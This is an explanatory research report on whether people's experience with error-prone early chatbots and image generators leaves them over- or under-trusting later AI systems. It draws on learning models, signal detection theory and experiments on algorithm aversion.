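# Does exposure to flawed early AI systems leave users miscalibrated about later systems?

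## What miscalibration about AI means and how old experience could cause it

Generative AI systems, which produce text, images, audio or video on request, came into wide use in 2022 and 2023, and the early versions made obvious mistakes. Chatbots cited books and court cases that did not exist, and image generators drew hands with six fingers. Later systems make fewer of these mistakes, and people who learned about AI from the early ones may now misjudge the newer ones. Researchers use the term "miscalibration" for a mismatch between how well a person thinks a system performs and how well it actually performs.

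A hypothetical librarian first tried a chatbot and an image generator in the spring of 2023. The chatbot gave her five sources on a local flood, two of which did not exist. The image generator made her a poster of a child with six fingers. She sensibly learned to look up every reference and to check the hands in pictures. By late 2026, when a colleague gives her a reading list drafted with a current model and a reader sends in a striking photograph of a damaged bridge, those lessons are more than three years old.

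They were good lessons when she learned them. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 case in which lawyers filed a court brief containing six case citations that a language model had made up. But the systems have changed a lot since then. One measure is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard academic questions with short, checkable answers. When it was introduced at the start of 2025, the best score on the full set was 8% (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). In September of that year, every reported score was still below 30%, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). The AI company Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That model scored 74.2% with tools, according to the benchmark table in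 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

The comparison is a little unfair to the older models. Phan and colleagues removed questions that the models of the day could answer, so low scores were partly by design, and the 2026 model had tools. The exam also doesn't measure how often a chatbot invents a reference. Still, the comparison suggests that a general impression from 2023 is probably out of date, though each particular weakness would still need to be checked separately.

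### Attitude and behaviour

Calibration is simple to define when the thing predicted is a number. A well-calibrated model, as Phan and colleagues use the term, is right on half of the questions where it states 50% confidence. The same test works for people. If the librarian thinks three in ten chatbot references are false when only one in a hundred is, she is badly calibrated about the chatbot. She can also be badly calibrated about herself, for instance if she believes she spots nine in ten synthetic photographs but spots only five in ten.

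Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will perform well, while reliance is whether the librarian accepts, checks or ignores its output. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes a similar distinction between being willing to be vulnerable to another party and acting on that party's advice. Trust and reliance often move together, but with an hour left before a deadline the librarian may use a chatbot she distrusts. She may also trust it and still look everything up, because a mistake would embarrass the library. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and argue that scores on a trust questionnaire do not show whether people rely on a system when they should. So early chatbot users who report low trust today may still accept good answers.

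Under-reliance means rejecting or not using a system when using it would give a better result, and over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong or that needed a check. Judging either requires knowing the correct answer, which experimenters usually build into the task. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) scores reliance from a participant's first answer, the AI's advice and the participant's final answer. Participants over-rely if they switch from a correct answer to wrong advice, and under-rely if they keep a wrong answer despite correct advice. When the first answer matches the advice, the method can't measure reliance because there is no way to tell whether the advice had any effect.

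Many of these errors stem from two well-known patterns, algorithm aversion and automation bias. Algorithm aversion is avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it does better than the alternative, and it leads to under-reliance. Automation bias is following an automated aid's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, and so missing the aid's errors, which leads to over-reliance. Both can occur even when the system has not changed.

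A mental model is a user's working picture of what a system does well and where it fails. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes how software updates can make that picture outdated. A user learns when to accept the system's outputs and when to reject them, but then the developer replaces the underlying model and the picture no longer fits. Users may not know about the change because, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, a company can change the model behind a product and keep the name. In this report, carry-over means the effect of beliefs about one system, version or task on beliefs about the next. Carry-over is not an error in itself, because past performance is evidence about future performance. How quickly a sensible learner should discount that evidence is a question for models of learning.

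### Outdated distrust and the outdated check

Suppose an AI gives the librarian's colleague a reading list of twenty items, all real and well chosen. She remembers the errors AI made in 2023 and throws the list away, or spends the afternoon compiling her own. This is outdated distrust, in which old errors lead her to reject output that is now good. People usually mean this when they complain that sceptics still judge AI by the free chatbots of years ago. The lost time and worse work are easy to overlook because nobody sees the list she would have had.

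Now suppose that she keeps the list but looks up all twenty references and finds that they exist. She passes it on with a summary that attributes to one real article a claim it does not contain. This is an outdated check. She looked for the old mistake and, when she didn't find it, concluded that the rest was sound. Such errors are a realistic worry. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how well people work with an AI assistant. The mistakes planted in the AI's drafts are of types that published studies find common in machine-written summaries. They include statements that the source does not contain, which a reader cannot catch by checking only that the source exists.

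An outdated check looks like automation bias, since a wrong output gets through in both cases. But in automation bias, people rely on the output instead of looking for evidence. The librarian did look, and may feel more confident for having done so. Advice to "always check AI output" would not help her much, because it doesn't tell her what to check.

With images, the old lesson is to look for artifacts, the visible flaws a generator leaves behind, as signs that a picture is synthetic. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) describe asking United States intelligence analysts in 2024 to explain their decisions about images. Before the researchers trained them, 58% of the analysts' comments mentioned anatomical flaws such as odd fingers. Checking the hands can stop working as generators improve, and it doesn't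 help with pictures that have no hands in them. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, someone posted an AI-made image of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Kamali and colleagues report that Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains until it could inspect the bridge, delaying 32 services. Checking anatomy would have been little help with this image, though nothing suggests that anyone at Network Rail relied on that check, and stopping the trains may well have been the right decision given what was at stake.

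One person can easily make both errors. The librarian might refuse the sound reading list because chatbots make things up, then accept the synthetic bridge because nothing in it looks wrong. She could even make both errors with a single document, by rewriting the correct paragraphs and leaving the misdescribed article alone. The errors don't cancel out, but an average hides them, because someone who rejects a good answer and accepts a bad one has a middling level of reliance on average.

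Under-reliance and over-reliance on AI can occur in the same experiment. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with the help of two AI systems. They missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer, and wrong AI answers misled them on 1.7% of the occasions when they had started out right. Some strong teams leaned towards under-reliance and some weak ones towards over-reliance. These figures don't measure the teams' past experience with AI, so they don't show what caused the errors.

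Old experience may also do no harm. Looking up a reference takes a minute and still catches invented ones. A habit from 2023 is outdated only if the effort it takes now outweighs the errors it prevents, or if it takes the place of a check that would work.

### Sensitivity and response bias

A person who calls every picture fake will catch every fake. That is no skill, and signal detection theory exists to separate skill from this sort of leaning. Count a hit when someone calls a synthetic image synthetic, and a false alarm when someone calls a real photograph synthetic. Sensitivity is the ability to tell the two apart. Response bias is the separate tendency to answer "real" or "fake" when unsure. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the usual formulas are:

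d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and zero means none. A negative c means people lean towards "fake", and a positive c means they lean towards "real".

The figures in this table are made up. Each row supposes 100 synthetic images and 100 real photographs.

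| Viewer | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks hands, images from 2023 | 80 | 20 | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Checks hands, images from 2026 | 30 | 20 | 55% | 0.32 | +0.68 |
| Suspects nearly everything, images from 2026 | 80 | 70 | 55% | 0.32 | −0.68 |

The two viewers of 2026 images have the same accuracy and the same sensitivity, but one accepts 70 synthetic images as real and the other rejects 70 real photographs. Readers of a study that reported only accuracy could not tell the two apart. Counting only the synthetic images caught would rate the suspicious viewer as highly as the competent viewer of 2023. Peh and colleagues likewise point out that tests of checking reward suspicion if they score only the errors that people catch.

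The value of c can shift without a change in the viewer's attitude. The viewer who checks hands has the same rule and the same false-alarm rate in both rows, yet c has moved towards "real" because the rule now flags fewer synthetic images. When the generator changes between two measurements, a shift in measured bias is weak evidence that the person has become more trusting.

Short tests cause a different problem because a perfect score makes z infinite. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), each person judged only ten real and ten synthetic portraits, and the analysis adds half a point to each count to keep z finite. For one AI model that detected every synthetic portrait, this correction lowered d′ from 5.50 to 3.41. Very high d′ values from small samples therefore call for some caution.

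The same theory applies to a person checking text for errors, who judges whether a statement is wrong rather than whether it is fake, and it lets us define outdated distrust exactly. Peh and colleagues state the standard result for how much evidence a checker should demand before calling a statement wrong. The threshold is how many times more likely the evidence must be if the statement is wrong than if it is right. Its best value is the odds that the statement is true, multiplied by a term for the stakes. If the share of false references falls from one in five to one in a hundred, the odds that a reference is true rise from 4:1 to 99:1, so the best threshold rises about 25-fold if the stakes stay the same. A librarian who still uses the threshold that was best in 2023 is now far too suspicious.

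High stakes have the opposite effect. If missing an error matters ten times as much as making a needless correction, the two thresholds fall to 0.4 and 9.9. In that case, she was right in 2023 to question even references that looked slightly more likely to be real than not, but in 2026 she should want fairly strong evidence against a reference before questioning it. The outdated check is a different kind of failure, because the evidence she gathers no longer separates good output from bad. Changing the threshold can't fix that, so she has to check something else.

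### A study that would answer the question

People who first used AI in 2023 saw earlier systems than people who first used it in 2026, but they are also probably more curious about technology and have had three more years of practice. Comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of early flaws, so a good study would have to create the early experience for its participants.

An experiment to test this would randomly assign people to one of two starting systems. One makes obvious errors, such as inventing, say, three of every ten references, and the other makes very few. Both groups do the same tasks for the same length of time and learn after each task whether the system was right. Everyone then switches to the same new system, which is better than the flawed starter. The new system must still make some errors, because otherwise people can't over-rely on it. Some of those errors must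 be of a new kind, such as a false description of a real article.

The researchers would then measure belief, reliance and error detection against the truth. To measure belief, they would ask each person how many of the next hundred outputs will be correct. To measure reliance, they would record each person's answer before and after the system's advice. To measure error detection, they would mix correct and faulty outputs and count hits and false alarms separately for the old and new kinds of error.

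If outdated distrust is real, people who began with the flawed system will underestimate its successor and reject more of its correct answers than people who did not. If their way of checking is outdated, they will catch the old kind of error at least as well as the other group but miss more of the new kind. If both groups miss the new errors equally often, those errors are simply hard to see, and the early flaws did not cause the misses. This last result is quite plausible, since Ibrahim and colleagues expect errors to become harder to detect as systems improve, because the output becomes more convincing, and this would affect everyone regardless of which system they used first.

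A difference between the groups would prove that early experience carries over, but not that starting with the flawed system caused the miscalibration. People who began with the good system might be the worse calibrated group because they expect too much. Comparing each group's beliefs with how well the system actually performs would settle this. Satisfaction ratings cannot, because a low rating could come from higher standards alone. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* raises the possibility that each new model lifts people's standards, so that they judge an unchanged system more harshly. The study should also run for weeks, since a bias that disappears after ten tasks would matter much less than one that lasts.

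Most existing studies have only part of this design. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), the typical test of whether trust is appropriate varies how trustworthy a system is and measures how much people rely on it. This shows whether people respond to the system they have now. In a recent example, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants matched their reliance to an AI advisor's reliability when they received true feedback, and in one experiment participants followed its advice 83% of the time from the first trial. The study did not follow the bad advisor with a better one. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) tracks expectations from one task to another, but not from one system to an improved one. Some researchers deliberately prevent carry-over. In *Asymmetric Trust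 Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), each participant saw only one version of the advising session, with or without errors, so that experience of one could not affect judgement of the other.

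## What models of learning predict when the system improves

A model of learning describes how a person's belief changes, or ought to change, with each new piece of evidence. Direct experiments are scarce, so these models can help work out what might happen to the librarian's beliefs about her chatbot when it improves. Their predictions differ widely, mostly depending on whether she allows for the possibility that the system has changed and whether she ever sees evidence that it has.

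### Counting right and wrong answers

The usual benchmark is the Beta-Binomial model. It treats a system's reliability as a single unknown number, the chance that any given answer is right. Two counts represent the learner's opinion: *a* for right answers and *b* for wrong ones. The counts can include imaginary answers that stand for whatever she expected before she started. Her estimate of reliability, *m*, is a / (a + b). After *s* more right answers and *f* more wrong ones it becomes:

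m = (a + s) / (a + b + s + f)

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* uses the same rule in the form of a step after each answer:

mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + (xₜ − mₜ₋₁) / (n₀ + t)

Here mₜ is the estimate after *t* new answers, and xₜ is 1 if the latest answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The weight of earlier experience is n₀ = a + b. The larger n₀ is, the less each new answer changes the estimate. To estimate n₀, the researchers asked participants what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong answer. Under the model, the gap between the two beliefs is 1/(n₀ + 1), so a gap of five percentage points means a person's existing opinion weighs as much as 19 answers.

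Suppose the librarian has checked 20 answers from the early chatbot and found 12 right, so she estimates its accuracy at 0.60. The developer then swaps in a model that is right 95% of the time, and 19 of the next 20 answers she checks are right. If she pools the old and new evidence, her estimate rises to (12 + 19) / 40, or 0.775. She therefore expects more than one answer in five to be wrong, although only one of the last 20 was. If the new model continues to get 95% right, her estimate will reach 0.90 after she has checked 120 of its answers.

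Real people may learn more slowly, since participants in that experiment updated at about half the rate the rule prescribes. A learner whose steps are half the size of these reaches about 0.69.

Under the delta rule, a standard model in psychology, a person moves her estimate a fixed share of the way towards each new outcome, however much experience she already has, so earlier experience gradually loses its influence. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) estimates users' trust in an AI assistant with a rule of this kind. If the librarian keeps 90% of her old belief at each answer, her original 0.60 has only 12% of the weight after 20 answers, and on average she reaches about 0.91. But her estimate is less stable because recent answers count more. She ends at 0.94 if the single wrong answer comes first and at 0.85 if it comes last.

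The table compares several learners, on the assumption that exactly 95% of the new answers are right. The numbers are illustrative.

| Learner | Belief after 20 new answers | After 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pools 20 old answers with the new ones | 0.775 | 0.89 |
| Moves half as far at each answer | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Pools 200 old answers (120 right) with the new ones | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Counts each old answer as a quarter of a new one | 0.88 | 0.93 |
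| Starts afresh | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Keeps 90% of the old belief at each answer | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The learner who starts afresh uses the same Beta-Binomial rule as the one who pools, but she discards the old counts. Starting with one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, she estimates the new system's reliability at 20/22. The pooling learner's error therefore comes from assuming that all 40 answers came from a system with constant reliability, not from the rule itself. Under that assumption, more experience with the early system makes the error larger. Someone who used the early chatbot ten times as much would barely change their estimate after 20 answers from the improved one.

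### Noticing that something has changed

The librarian can suspect that the model has changed without being told. Given her record of 12 right and 8 wrong, she should expect an unchanged system to get 19 or more answers right out of 20 in only about one run in 130. Exactly 19 right is about 7.5 times as likely from a replacement she knows nothing about as from the old system. If she thought beforehand that a replacement was as likely as not, she should now be about 88% sure of it and estimate reliability at 0.89. If she gave it only one chance in ten, her estimate should be 0.84, so even a modest suspicion of change corrects a good part of the error.

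Psychologists have models that do something similar. The one in *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* uses a delta rule whose learning rate α varies:

α = Ω + (1 − Ω)τ

Ω is the probability that a change has just occurred, and τ is how uncertain the learner already was, relative to the noise in the outcomes. The learner updates at her ordinary rate when Ω is near zero and drops the old belief altogether when Ω is 1.

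Improvement is harder to detect from a system's right and wrong answers than deterioration is. A system that is 95% accurate is only about 1.6 times as likely to give a right answer as one that is 60% accurate, so each right answer is weak evidence that the system has improved. The less accurate system is eight times as likely to give a wrong answer, so a few wrong answers quickly show that a good system has got worse.

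*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) compared several models of learning using data from 240 students who classified ships with an automated aid. After every classification, the students saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the aid's next recommendation would be right. In most conditions, the aid's reliability changed without warning. In one of these, the aid was right 55% of the time for the first 40 classifications and 95% for the next 40.

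Among students whose judgements clearly fit one model best, a Beta model with a fixed reliability was the best fit for only 0% to 9%, depending on the condition. People gave recent answers more weight than that model allows. In seven of eight conditions, the best model overall was a two-speed delta rule, in which a person keeps a slow and a fast estimate of reliability and reports the slow one unless the two are far apart.

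This is good evidence against complete pooling, but it doesn't mean people correct themselves quickly. In the condition where the aid started at 60%, the average learning rates were 0.03 and 0.38, and the average gap needed to switch to the fast estimate was 0.35. If a librarian had those settings, her estimate would be only about 0.76 after her 20 new answers, because the gap never gets large enough for her to switch. These averages may not describe individual students, who varied a lot. Depending on the condition, the best model for between 7% and 47% of the clearly classified students included no learning.

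The students also saw the correct answer after every trial, which chatbot users often do not, and they had no option to stop using the aid.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the "hot stove effect" after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and never sat on one again, even a cold one. People repeat what went well and avoid what went badly, which biases them against options that at first look worse than they are. They discover when they have overestimated an option because they keep choosing it, but they stop choosing an option they underestimate and so never learn that it is better than they thought.

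If many people each try ten answers from a chatbot that is right 70% of the time, about 15% of them will see nine or ten right answers and expect too much. They will keep using it and correct their expectations. Another 15% will see five or fewer right answers and expect too little. If these people give up, their expectations stay too low, so only the underestimates last, even though both errors were equally likely at first.

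The pessimists in that example were unlucky, but when systems improve, users can become too pessimistic without any bad luck. The librarian's 12 right answers out of 20 may have been a fair sample of the 2023 chatbot, and giving it up may have been sensible. Her estimate became wrong later, when the developer replaced the model after she had stopped using it. None of the learning rules in the table can correct her estimate, because they all update only on new answers and she no longer sees any.

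There is some evidence that seeing errors makes people less willing to use an AI tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants who had seen a tool make one error offered an average of $0.27 to use it, while those who had seen five offered $0.21. People may also keep using a system but follow its advice less. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that people moved less towards AI advice after the AI seemed to make an obvious mistake, though the effect was considerably smaller with statistical controls. Neither result shows that people would miss a later improvement.

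Denrell proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even when people use an option less after bad results rather than avoiding it completely, and that most learners who follow Bayes' rule still end up underestimating the option. A librarian who now tries the chatbot once a month would need 20 months to see the 20 answers in the example, and by then the developer may well have replaced the model again.

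Denrell and March point out that slower adaptation reduces the bias, because people who are slow to give up get more experience with the option. But it also makes people stick with options that really are poor. A lawyer who gave up a chatbot in 2023 because it invented court cases may have been better off overall, even if she returned to it a year too late.

Missing feedback probably doesn't fully explain why people underuse an option that has improved. Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez (2022), in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, had 525 people choose 100 times between a safe option worth 250 points and a risky one worth either 500 or nothing. For some, the chance of winning 500 rose steadily from 1% to 100%. For others, it fell from 100% in the same steps. The risky option was the better bet for about half of the trials in both groups, yet people chose it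 55% of the time when it was getting worse and only 35% when it was getting better. The difference persisted among participants who saw what both options paid on every trial, so some people fail to act on an improvement even when they can see the evidence for it. Participants who relied more on recent experience adapted better to both improvement and decline.

Giving an improved system a new name might help users reassess it. *The Evaluative Advantage of Novel Alternatives* (2016) argues that negative estimates build up over time and so weigh more on old options than on similar new ones. Two experiments with more than 1,500 people in total supported this. If that applies to AI, a former user might try a new product but ignore an equally large improvement to the one she abandoned.

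### A simulation of accepting, checking and working alone

People who quit using a system miss evidence about it, and people who accept every answer without checking also learn little about how often it is wrong. Biswas (2026) simulated both possibilities in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, using 400 agents who each face 100 tasks. For each task, an agent works alone, accepts the AI's answer or verifies it, and mostly picks the option with the best expected result after costs. An agent who verifies learns whether the answer was correct, partly correct or wrong. An agent who accepts gets a weaker signal that is biased towards optimism, and an agent who works alone gets no direct evidence about the AI.

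In the basic version, agents with a poor AI ended up trusting it slightly less when they saw its errors through verification (0.497 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when they did not (0.534). Biswas found a much larger effect after making unchecked use more attractive to agents who saw their neighbours doing it. The AI stayed equally poor as this social pull went from zero to its strongest setting, but the share of tasks on which agents verified fell from 29% to 0.2%. Over-reliance, measured by the severity of the errors that agents accepted unchecked, rose from 0.30 to 0.52.

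On hard tasks, over-reliance was 0.12 with a good AI and 0.28 with a poor one. But agents with the good AI lost more compared with the best choices open to them, because they deferred too much. When they disagreed with the AI and would have done better to rely on themselves, they relied on themselves only 4.5% of the time, against 26% for agents with the poor AI.

Biswas holds the AI's quality fixed within each run, so the simulation can't show what happens to agents who start with a poor system and then get a better one. The results also come from simulated agents, and Biswas presents them as hypotheses to test. Still, the model's rules suggest how the hot stove effect could weaken in a real workplace, because agents in the networked version learn from their neighbours' experiences as well as their own. The librarian might give up the chatbot and still hear from a colleague that its references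 are now sound. But if her colleagues don't check the references either, their reports will be too favourable.

### When old evidence should still count

The librarian need not start afresh with every new version. Similarly, when an AI moves to a different kind of work, a user who knows little about the new task can reasonably learn something from the old one, because the same model does both. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* uses a benchmark that is too strict here. It assumes that a rational user would reset her beliefs when the task changes, so it counts any carry-over as a departure from the benchmark.

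The case for carry-over between versions is stronger still. A developer may build successive models with similar data and similar methods, and they can share weaknesses as a result. Let *w* be the value of one old answer as a fraction of a new one. The librarian's estimate is then:

m = (12w + 19) / (20w + 20)

Leaving aside any prior opinion, she should expect 0.95 if the versions have nothing in common (w = 0), 0.88 if w is 0.25, and 0.775 if the versions are equally reliable (w = 1). So if people with bad early experiences expect less from a new system, that does not by itself prove bias, because they may have given the old answers no more weight than they should.

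Engineers face this problem when they replace safety-critical software, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a two-stage model that some assessors use. It treats each system's failure rate as a draw from a common distribution, which reflects how good the development process is. Failures of old systems are evidence about the process, and so about the next system it produces. The model's weakness is its assumption that the systems are similar, which is often hard to justify for software.

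Knowing only that a new system is probably better supports surprisingly weak conclusions about how often it will fail. If the old system fails on a share *p* of occasions, and an assessor has confidence *c* that the new one fails no more often, Littlewood and colleagues show that the worst expected failure rate consistent with those beliefs is 1 − c(1 − p). For the old chatbot, p is 0.40. If the librarian is 90% sure that its replacement is no worse, the worst case is a failure rate of 0.46, which is higher than before because the remaining 10% of doubt allows for a system that always fails. This is extreme caution for a reading list, but it explains why an assessor would want to test the new system instead of relying on its reputation.

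Carry-over can also make people too optimistic. Littlewood and colleagues show that this can happen when an assessor starts from her beliefs about the old system and updates on tests of the new one, even if she is certain that the new system is no worse. The improvement might have turned a terrible system into a mediocre one, which is more likely to pass a run of tests, so passing them is less reassuring. In one of their examples, the new system passes all 10,000 tests. The cautious estimate is then 1.4 failures per 10,000 uses, whereas updating the old beliefs directly would give about 0.8.

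A single figure for reliability also hides how long different weaknesses last. A new chatbot might invent far fewer references than the old one but misdescribe real articles almost as often. The librarian should then heavily discount her experience of invented references, but only slightly discount her experience of misdescribed articles. *The road not taken* cites a finding that people generalize negative information more readily than positive information to things with similar features, which gives some reason to expect them to apply too much of their bad experience to the new system.

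### When an old cue stops working

So far, old evidence has made the librarian too suspicious. With images, the same assumption that nothing has changed can make her too trusting.

Suppose that early generators produced malformed hands in 60% of fake images, and that 2% of real photographs also seem to show malformed hands because of odd angles or blur. Newer generators produce malformed hands in only 5% of fakes. These numbers are illustrative, as is the assumption that half of all the images she sees are fake. The chance that an image with sound hands is fake used to be:

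(0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 0.29

It is now:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 0.49

Before she looks at the hands, the chance that an image is fake is 50%. Sound hands used to lower that chance by 21 percentage points, to 29%, but now lower it by less than one point. If she still assumes 29%, she is overconfident that each image with sound hands is real. If she accepts all of these images, she now lets through 95 of every 100 fakes, up from 40.

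Malformed hands are still a sign of a fake, but a weaker one. An image with bad hands used to have a 97% chance of being fake and now has a 71% chance. The change matters more where fakes are rarer. If only one image in ten is fake, the chance falls from 77% to 22%, so most of the images she would call fake because of their hands are real photographs. In the same setting, an image with sound hands has about a 10% chance of being fake. She would be right to accept most such images, but almost entirely because fakes are rare, since checking the hands barely changes the odds.

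Learning could correct this in principle. Say she learned the 60% figure from 100 fakes and then sees 20 new ones, all labelled as fake, and one has malformed hands. If she pools the evidence, she will estimate that 51% of fakes (61 of 120) have malformed hands. She would then put the chance that an image with normal hands is fake at 33%, when the true figure is 49%. In practice she will often do worse, because nobody labels the images for her. When she accepts a fake as real, she counts it as another real photograph with normal hands, so her rule seems to be working.

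### How the predictions differ

Pooling and avoidance could each cause lasting distrust, but in different people. If people pool old and new evidence, the heaviest users of early systems should be the slowest to update, because they have the most old answers to outweigh. If people avoid the system after bad early experiences (the hot stove effect), those who tried it briefly and left should have the most outdated views, but they should also be fairly easy to persuade once they return. Someone who quit after five right answers and five wrong ones would raise her estimate of the system's accuracy to 0.80 after 20 good answers, even if she pooled them all.

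People who give recent answers a lot of weight, or who realise that the system has changed, are likely to correct their view of it quickly, as long as they keep using it and find out whether its answers were right. Within a few dozen answers, it should make little difference whether they started with a flawed system or a good one.

False reassurance should appear among people who never stopped using AI. More practice would help them only if it came with feedback on the errors they missed.

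An experiment could distinguish some of these possibilities by giving all participants the same flawed system and then the same better one, which half could avoid and half had to use. The distrust should last mainly among those who could avoid the better system if avoidance causes it, but if pooling is the cause, those who had to use the system should also be slow to update.

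## Experiments on early errors by a single system

The models of learning differ on how long a bad first experience should affect someone's judgement. Researchers can test what people actually do by letting them watch a system make mistakes and then asking whether they want to keep using it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) did this in five studies with 2,367 participants in *Algorithm Aversion*, which introduced the term.

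### Choosing a forecaster after seeing it err

In three of the studies, participants played an admissions officer at a business school. They read eight facts about a real past student, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted the student's performance as a percentile of the class. In the other two studies, participants ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's for students and 90–97% larger for airline passengers.

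In four of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. The first group saw the model's forecasts next to the true results, the second made their own forecasts and saw how those turned out, the third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own, except in the last study, where the alternative to the model was an earlier participant's forecasts. In the first study, participants made a single choice for ten forecasts, and each forecast earned them a dollar if it fell within five percentiles of the true result.

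In all four studies, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. This was true even of people who had watched both forecasters, although 83% of them, across all five studies, had seen the model do better. When Dietvorst and colleagues looked only at people who had seen the model do better, those people still chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the airline studies the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

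The effect varied a lot in size. Converted from the paper's test statistics, the correlation between having watched both forecasters and rejecting the model was 0.38 and 0.23 in the two student studies, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was only 0.12 and 0.15 in the two airline studies, where the model's lead was much larger. A larger lead may weaken the effect, but the airline studies also recruited online and asked people to bet on one forecast, and those differences could explain the smaller correlations.

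On average, these people still overestimated the model. Seeing its errors made their beliefs about it more accurate, even though it made their choices worse. In the first study, the model's forecasts fell within five percentiles of the truth about 18% of the time. People who had not seen it perform estimated about 47%, those who had watched both forecasters estimated 37%, and those who had watched only the model estimated 28%.

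Part of the explanation is that people judged the model and themselves by different standards. Before seeing any results, they had more confidence in the model than in their own forecasts. Seeing the model's errors lowered their confidence in it, but seeing their own larger errors hardly lowered their confidence in themselves. Their confidence in the two ended up about equal, and most people who were equally confident in both chose the human. Participants who had seen only the model's results also lacked information about their own errors and had to guess at them. They thought their own forecasts would be close enough 33% of the time, but the true figure was 14%.

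Lower confidence in the model doesn't fully explain why people who had seen it perform relied on it less. In the larger airline study, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to forecast perfectly. Of these, 55% of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not. Those who didn't bet on it were under-relying on a forecaster they believed to be better. A survey that measured only how accurate they thought the model was would have missed this, and might even have classed them as too trusting.

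People in the same study also started with very high expectations. Those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. In psychology, the "perfect automation schema" is the idea that people expect automation to be nearly flawless and so react strongly when it fails, but Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note that more recent research contradicts it.

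Participants also rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. They were probably right about this model, which the researchers had built once from past data. But someone who believes the same of a chatbot will treat its old errors as permanent while forgiving a colleague's. The pooling learner makes the same assumption of constant reliability, which slows its learning. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that convincing people that models can learn might reduce algorithm aversion, though they did not test this.

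### Errors at the start and errors at the end

In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) varied when the errors came, which Dietvorst and colleagues had not done. Their simulated system named insects and other arthropods in photographs. They recruited 116 people and analysed data from 111. About half had taken at least a year of university entomology courses, and the rest knew little or nothing about the subject. Everyone saw the same 40 outputs, 19 right and 21 wrong, but some saw all the right ones first and others saw all the wrong ones first. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five images.

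Whether the errors came first or last made no significant difference to the novices. They trusted the system throughout and overestimated its accuracy, presumably because they couldn't tell when it was wrong and nobody told them. Among the experts, those who saw the errors first reported much lower trust on average than those who saw them last.

That average is weaker evidence than it seems, because an unbiased expert whose trust simply tracked her running count of right and wrong answers would also show a large gap. At the eight points where the researchers asked about trust, her count would average 80% correct if the right answers came first and 17% if the errors came first.

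Two other results are harder to explain this way. Experts who saw correct outputs first lost a lot of trust, while those who saw errors first gained only a little. If trust had followed the running count, the two changes would have been about the same size, because the count fell from 100% to 47.5% in one order and rose from 0% to 47.5% in the other. And when asked at the end how accurate the system had been, experts who had started with the correct outputs gave higher estimates, although both groups had seen the same 40 images. If they had given recent answers more weight, their estimates would have been lower than the other group's. On a general trust questionnaire given at the same time, the effect of order narrowly missed statistical significance.

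The experts' written comments suggest that some noticed the improvement but discounted it. Of the 27 who saw errors first, eight said their trust had risen slightly, eleven said they never trusted the system, and five said their trust had fallen, even though the system got all of the last 19 images right. One wrote that accuracy had improved towards the end but that the earlier misidentifications "were too scandalous". This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the librarian's situation. Still, the system was wrong more often than right overall, and nobody told the experts that it had changed, so their distrust was not unreasonable.

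The novices' results matter too, because an early flaw can make people distrust a system only if they notice it. A six-fingered hand in an AI-generated image is obvious, but an invented court case looks real until someone looks it up. Early chatbot users who never checked may have developed no distrust to carry over to later systems.

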